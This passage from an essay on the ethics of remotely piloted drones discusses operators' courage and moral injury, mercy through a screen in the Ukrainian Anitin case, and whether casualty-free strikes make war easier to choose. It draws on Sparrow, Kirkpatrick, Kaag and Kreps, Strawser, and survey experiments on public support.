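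The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick defended the operators' courage in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2015. He accused critics of drones of thinking too narrowly about courage, as if only bodily danger required it, and of ignoring the risks that operators do face. Sparrow (2015), in *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare*, conceded much of this. Two recent studies had found that some operators showed symptoms of PTSD and other mental health problems, at rates comparable to those of pilots in crewed aircraft. Anyone who knows of this risk and does the job anyway arguably needs courage.

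He still denied that psychological injury proves moral courage, since a person can be traumatised by something he had no qualms about doing. But he accepted published accounts of operators who watched people for weeks before killing them and struggled with what they had done. He also agreed that refusing an immoral order takes moral courage. Olsthoorn retells an example of similar firmness from Peter Lee, who studied British Reaper drone crews. On her first day supervising a crew, an acting sergeant correctly insisted that a supposed parcel on the back of a Taliban target's motorbike was a child, although everyone else present disagreed.

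Later research also casts doubt on the idea that drone operators are detached. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) cites a study in which drone crews had more psychiatric symptoms than pilots of crewed aircraft. But it adds that most operators suffer neither PTSD nor moral injury, the lasting distress of having violated one's own values. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) suggests that safety may add to the strain, because facing danger usually gives combatants a sense of moral permission that remote operators lack.

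Despite these concessions, Sparrow argued that the operators' courage is mostly not *martial*. Medics and chaplains also risk psychological harm, but nobody calls their courage martial. Lawyers and supply officers may also have to refuse immoral orders. Conscientious objectors may need more moral courage than anyone, but it would be odd to call them models of martial courage. He made one exception, for operators who kill fully aware of how serious it is. In his view, operators "may fight wars" but do not go to war or engage in combat.

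Kirkpatrick answered in *Reply to Sparrow* (2015). According to Rebera and Wood, he insists that operators engage in combat and that their courage is therefore martial, which leaves him and Sparrow in deadlock. Olsthoorn calls the dispute "somewhat semantic" and concludes that operators need moral courage more than martial courage.

The label matters for medals, but Sparrow's practical worry does not depend on it. He fears that soldiers will lack physical courage when they need it, so the issue is whether practising moral courage also develops physical courage. Sparrow notes Olsthoorn's earlier argument that the two are only weakly related, if at all. If so, Kirkpatrick could be right about the operators without answering Sparrow's worry. Rebera and Wood see a closer connection. They cite the psychologist Norman Dixon, who thought that most men fear disgrace more than death. A soldier may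 leave the trench to attack mainly because he fears letting his comrades down, and an operator can feel that fear too.

### Rebera and Wood's case for a modest change

Rebera and Wood accept that drones change what the virtues require, but they think Sparrow exaggerates the change. Their reply on honour is the weakest part of their case. They compare drone targets to fleeing soldiers, who cannot shoot back for the moment. An army may still attack fleeing soldiers because they could regroup. But the targets of a distant drone crew will never be able to shoot back at it. Rebera and Wood also miss Sparrow's position, since he mentions the dishonour of one-sided killing only as an intuition that he finds hard to justify.

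Rebera and Wood also resist a proposal from Renic and the political scientist Marcus Schulzke that remote crews should rely more on rules than on virtues. Schulzke argues that rules make conduct more uniform and easier to check, and that crews in no danger have time to interpret them. Rebera and Wood answer that a rule is clear only in easy cases, where a person of good character would also know what to do, and that hard cases take judgement under either approach. They conclude that armies should concentrate on teaching practical wisdom, the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation and weigh it well. In their view, safety mainly gives soldiers better conditions for using that judgement.

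Their best evidence about mercy comes from Ukraine. In 2023 Ukrainian drone pilots chased a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches until he raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick, but they hesitated. Officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred briefly and ordered them to take him prisoner, and a drone guided him to Ukrainian positions. The pilot who first contacted him said that, although Anitin was an enemy who had killed Ukrainians, "I still felt sorry for him".

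Anitin's surrender refutes the claim that nobody can feel compassion through a screen, unless Sparrow denies that the pilot's pity was real. It also shows that several people can make a humane decision together. But sparing Anitin may not have been mercy in Sparrow's sense. The law of war forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, so once the Ukrainians believed him, they had a duty to hold their fire. A single incident also cannot show how often pilots reject such pleas, or how months of this work affect their character.

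The pilots were also much closer to the fighting, and to danger, than the operators Sparrow has in mind, so the case tests the effect of the screen but not of safety or great distance. Anitin could surrender because Ukrainian troops were close enough for him to walk to, whereas a man who raises his hands to an American drone over Yemen may have nobody to surrender to, even if the crew pities him.

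## Does safety for one side make war too easy to choose?

Sparrow suspects that soldiers who must face danger will fight only for causes they believe are worth it. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps make a similar argument about voters and governments. They argue that when a country loses none of its own soldiers in a war, its citizens take little notice, and its leaders may start or prolong wars when they otherwise would not. This could be true even if every strike were justified, hitting a legitimate target and killing fewer bystanders than any other weapon would.

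### The ring of Gyges

In *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, published in 2012 in the *New York Times* philosophy series The Stone, Kaag and Kreps retell the story of Gyges from Plato's *Republic*. Gyges, a shepherd, finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, slip past the guards, kill the king and take his place. He runs almost no risk, and because he can avoid the guards he has to kill only his target, but he still commits murder. Kaag and Kreps fear that people who see this in Gyges's case still treat drone killings as justified because they are precise and safe for the attacker.

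Their best example is the legal defense of the 2011 air campaign in Libya. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president may keep American forces in hostilities without the approval of Congress. When critics asked why the campaign did not violate it, the Obama administration answered that the operation involved no American ground troops, no American casualties and no serious threat of casualties. The administration was using the attackers' safety as a reason not to ask Congress. But the campaign also used crewed jets, so drones were only part of what made it safe.

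Kaag and Kreps make the same point about precision with the example of a skilled dentist who painlessly removes the wrong tooth. Officials who say that drones limit "collateral damage" may mean that missiles hit only what the crew aims at, or that they hit only lawful targets. Better cameras and missiles help with aiming, but somebody still has to judge who is a lawful target. In *The Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contemporary Conflict* (*Polity*, 2012), Kreps and Kaag criticise American officials for relying on precision to show that strikes meet the legal rules on sparing civilians and keeping harm proportionate. The peace scholar David Cortright goes further in *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012). He grants that drones can lower civilian casualties, but thinks this matters less than whether a state should use force at all.

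Strawser could accept all of this. His duty applies only where a strike is already justified, so he does not argue that a state ought to kill someone because it can do so safely. If one of the king's bodyguards had worn the ring to stop Gyges, hardly anyone would object to the ring. Kaag and Kreps do not mention Strawser in the *Times* essay, which criticizes a general complacency about drones. They come closer to addressing his position in their 2014 book, *Drone Warfare*. According to a review in Technology and Society, they consider whether using drones might sometimes be morally obligatory and argue that it is not.

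### Who bears the cost?

Their argument about moral hazard is harder for Strawser to accommodate. The term comes from insurance. A driver whose policy covers theft may stop locking the car, because the insurer will pay for the loss. Targeted killing used to endanger soldiers or agents, and leaders risked public anger if any of them died or were captured. Drones remove most of that risk, so almost all the harm falls on people abroad. Those people have less recourse than an insurer, who can raise a careless driver's premium, because villagers in Pakistan, for example, have no vote in American elections.

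Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) recounts two incidents in Bosnia in 1995 that illustrate how much more attention the loss of an aircraft draws when a pilot is involved. Bosnian Serb forces shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, who evaded capture for six days, and his rescue became a major media event. That August the United States lost an unarmed Predator drone over Bosnia, and few people took much notice.

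In the book, Kaag and Kreps trace their worry to Immanuel Kant's essay on perpetual peace. Kant thought that leaders who answer to their citizens would be wary of war because citizens fund it and die in it. If none of a country's own soldiers die, that restraint weakens, and Kaag and Kreps doubt that legislators or judges will replace it. A legislator who votes against strikes may be blamed for the next terrorist attack but seldom gets credit if none happens. Courts usually defer to the government on national security. A special court could review strikes in advance, but it might approve them without real scrutiny.

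The reviewer for Technology and Society objects that many of these problems apply to American counterterrorism in general, and that drones may be more a symptom than a cause. Kaag and Kreps's recommendations partly support this objection. They want the United States to reconsider the 2001 law that authorised force against those behind the September 11 attacks, and to work for international agreements on how states use drones. Strawser could support both measures and still hold that there is a duty to use drones. Kaag and Kreps also want to limit the spread of armed drones, which is harder to reconcile with telling every just army to use them.

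### Forty strikes instead of ten

The duty to use drones and the objection that they make war too easy to choose can both be right. Suppose a government sends crewed aircraft on ten raids a year against militants, and each raid kills six bystanders. It then switches to drones, which kill two bystanders per strike. Because no pilot can die, ministers approve targets they would once have rejected, and the number of attacks rises to forty a year. Bystander deaths rise from sixty a year to eighty, even though each attack kills a third as many as before.

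An officer ordered to destroy one of the forty targets, who can choose between a jet and a drone, should send the drone because it spares four bystanders and puts no pilot in danger. The same is true of the other thirty-nine attacks. But ten of the strikes replace the old raids and save forty lives, while the thirty extra strikes kill sixty people who would otherwise have lived. The government could have made up to thirty strikes a year without killing more bystanders than it did before.

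The extra strikes might still be worthwhile if they prevented attacks that would have killed hundreds. If they mostly killed minor figures, Strawser could say that they were never justified, so the duty to use drones didn't apply to them. On that view, the government should have kept the drones and made only the original ten attacks, killing twenty bystanders instead of sixty.

That would be the best outcome, but a parliament deciding whether to buy drones has to consider how ministers will use them as well as how they should. A man who knows he will finish a bottle of whisky has a reason not to buy it, even though he could stop after one glass. Sparrow makes the same point about the statistics, arguing that any count of the lives drones save must also include the deaths in attacks that would not have happened without them.

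The increase in Pakistan was much larger than fourfold. Walsh and Schulzke report that the United States never made more than four strikes a year there before 2008. It made about 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010. The crews' safety cannot explain the timing, because they had been just as safe in 2007. The rules, however, changed in early 2008. Until then the United States had attacked named militant leaders, but now it also allowed "signature strikes" on groups of armed men who behaved like militants. The number of strikes fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. Walsh and Schulzke connect this decline with stricter procedures, although it began before the new procedures of 2012. Safety may have made the increase politically easy, but officials still had to decide on it, and they were later able to reduce the number of strikes.

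### Disarming alone and disarming together

In "Moral Predators", Strawser objects that such reasoning would rule out every weapon with a large advantage and that it relies on doubtful predictions. Both objections apply to Kaag and Kreps as well. Any military advantage makes war easier to choose. Body armour and field hospitals also make war less deadly for the side that has them, yet nobody wants soldiers to go without them so that politicians will be more careful. And a commander who sends a crewed jet today exposes its pilot to certain danger in the hope of discouraging an unjust war that may never happen.

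This is a good reason not to ask a commander, or even a single state, to give up drones. A state that gave them up alone would endanger its own pilots and might not prevent any wars. The same reason does not count against Sparrow's arms control proposal, under which rival states accept the same limits. In a note to his 2013 chapter, Sparrow points out that a tendency to make war more likely is a traditional reason for limiting a weapon, and he sees no special difficulty in judging whether a weapon has that tendency. He adds that states might reasonably restrict drones even if some older weapons are just as dangerous, because agreeing to limit a new and controversial weapon is easier than making states scrap weapons they already own.

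Strawser's principle is compatible with such a treaty, because it requires commanders to choose a means that does not violate the demands of justice, and breaking a treaty would presumably violate them. The problem with Sparrow's proposal is practical. Only the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom were early users of armed drones, but Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, report that fifteen more countries had acquired them by 2016. If arms control is easiest while a weapon is new, states have already missed much of their chance to restrict armed drones.

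### Do drones make voters more willing to fight?

If Kaag and Kreps are right, people should be more willing to support an attack when none of their own soldiers can die in it. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a mock news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Some respondents read that the United States would attack with drones, which would put no American personnel at risk, while others read that it would use crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Everyone rated the plan from 1 ("definitely do not carry out attack") to 7 ("definitely carry out attack"). The researchers ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and again on 1,202 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

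People supported drone strikes slightly more than an attack by paratroopers. In the representative sample, after adjustment for age, party and other characteristics, the odds of a higher rating were 28 percent lower for paratroopers. In the online sample they were about 35 percent lower. Support did not differ significantly between drones and crewed aircraft in either sample. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that after decades of American air superiority, the public sees nearly all air attacks as safe. The lack of a significant difference helps Strawser, because his duty mainly concerns the choice between a drone and a crewed aircraft. If voters react to both in the same way, replacing one with the other should not make them much more willing to go to war.

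Another of their experiments tested moral hazard more directly by looking at last resort, the condition on which Galliott's argument depends. About 1,150 people read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. In some versions the US defense secretary said that alternatives, such as airlifting more Iraqi troops, were likely to work, and in others that they were unlikely to. If drones create a moral hazard, people who read about a drone strike should care little about the alternatives, because they have nothing to lose from the strike. Instead, good alternatives reduced support for drone strikes, air strikes and ground attacks alike, generally by 10 to 20 percentage points.

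Even the modest preference for drones over ground troops may arise partly because respondents assume that governments send drones to places that are especially dangerous for soldiers. They would then be judging two different conflicts, not two ways of fighting the same one. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) ran three experiments in which they led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops. Support for the two then no longer differed.

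The results from Europe are similar. Alparone and colleagues surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022, using a version of the Yemen story. Average support on the seven-point scale was 4.00 for a drone strike and 3.77 for paratroopers. Reminding people that drones put no soldiers at risk raised support for the drone strike only to 4.06. The difference came mostly from Poland, and in Germany it was not significant. Telling people that drone strikes have often killed civilians lowered support by more than a point.

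American respondents also cared about civilians. In an earlier experiment that Lawfare described, people read about a raid that would cause about 25 American military casualties, a drone strike that would probably fail, or a drone strike that would kill civilians. The likelihood of civilian deaths seemed to affect their support most. According to The American Prospect, the experimenter still thought drones could make using force easier and "perhaps tempting" for presidents.

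These experiments count against the idea that safety makes voters reckless, but they are weaker evidence against Kaag and Kreps's claim that it makes voters inattentive. Chapa (2025), reviewing Paul Lushenko and Shyam Raman's book *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*, stresses that survey questions must be suitable proxies for what researchers want to know. These surveys are a poor proxy for public attention, because everyone in the experiments had just read about the attack, and some had read about the civilians it might kill. Kaag and Kreps worry about strikes that most people never hear about, where civilian deaths are few at a time but "add up". The surveys suggest that the public would be an effective check on such a campaign if it knew about it, but they don't measure how often it does. They also measure voters' opinions, while officials made the decisions in Pakistan and Libya.

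### When war is too hard to choose

In a chapter of Strawser's collection *Killing by Remote Control*, Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu respond to this objection by arguing that making intervention easier can be good. Governments sometimes fail to stop massacres abroad because they are unwilling to lose their own soldiers for strangers. If drones reduced that risk, some governments might intervene where they should have anyway.

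This is a serious point, because Kaag and Kreps need to show both that drones lead to more uses of force and that most of the additional uses are bad. Fear of casualties discourages a government from rescuing people as well as from attacking them. But it doesn't follow that removing this fear would mostly help people who need rescue. A government that expects few casualties of its own may also attack people who pose no great threat, and it has a more obvious interest in killing its enemies than in protecting foreigners.

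Both sides can cite the 2011 intervention in Libya. According to Walsh and Schulzke, American officials believed that Muammar Gaddafi's government was likely to massacre civilians, and the Pentagon acknowledged 145 drone strikes there between April and October. Beauchamp and Savulescu hope drones will make this kind of intervention easier. But the Obama administration also said it did not need approval from Congress for the campaign, because no Americans were in danger.

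### "There's no downside"

The dispute reached a wider public in August 2012, when the *Guardian* quoted Strawser on drones: "It's all upside. There's no downside." He added that drones tended to be more accurate and that the burden of argument should shift to their opponents. Many readers took this as a defence of the American campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen. The remark was less careful than his article, which set conditions on the duty to use drones.

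Four days later he published a clarification in the same newspaper. He separated the morality of killing by remote control from American policy, and wrote that anyone who thinks targeted killing is wrong should object to the policy, "not this particular way of implementing it". He had also told the *Guardian* that he worried about how his students, many of them senior officers, might use his arguments, and called this "the thought that keeps me up at night".

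Nick Scott, who quotes these passages for the Foreign Policy Association, objected that the abstract question has no importance apart from the policy, and that a philosopher who teaches military officers has a responsibility to address how they will use drones. In an article for Al Jazeera, the historian Mark LeVine criticised Strawser's reliance on conditional arguments. Bertram (2012), in *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments*, thought that much of LeVine's article would "grate with philosophers", but singled out this criticism for discussion. An argument of the form "if the war is just, use drones" does not imply that any actual war is just, but a reader who already believes in the war may still take it as support.

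Strawser defended the distinction again in a later essay for the website 3 Quarks Daily. The sociologist Lisa Hajjar objected that treating the drone as a weapon in the abstract hides how states use it. Scott overstates the point when he says that the abstract question does not matter. An officer with a justified mission still has to decide whether to risk a pilot. Hajjar's objection is harder to dismiss, because if a weapon changes which attacks a government makes, that effect is relevant to whether the government should have it.

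Strawser can blame the policy rather than the drone only if the government would have followed much the same policy without drones. That is hard to believe in the case of Pakistan, which Olsthoorn names as a place where governments use drones but would never send a crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke put the total number of strikes there at around 421.
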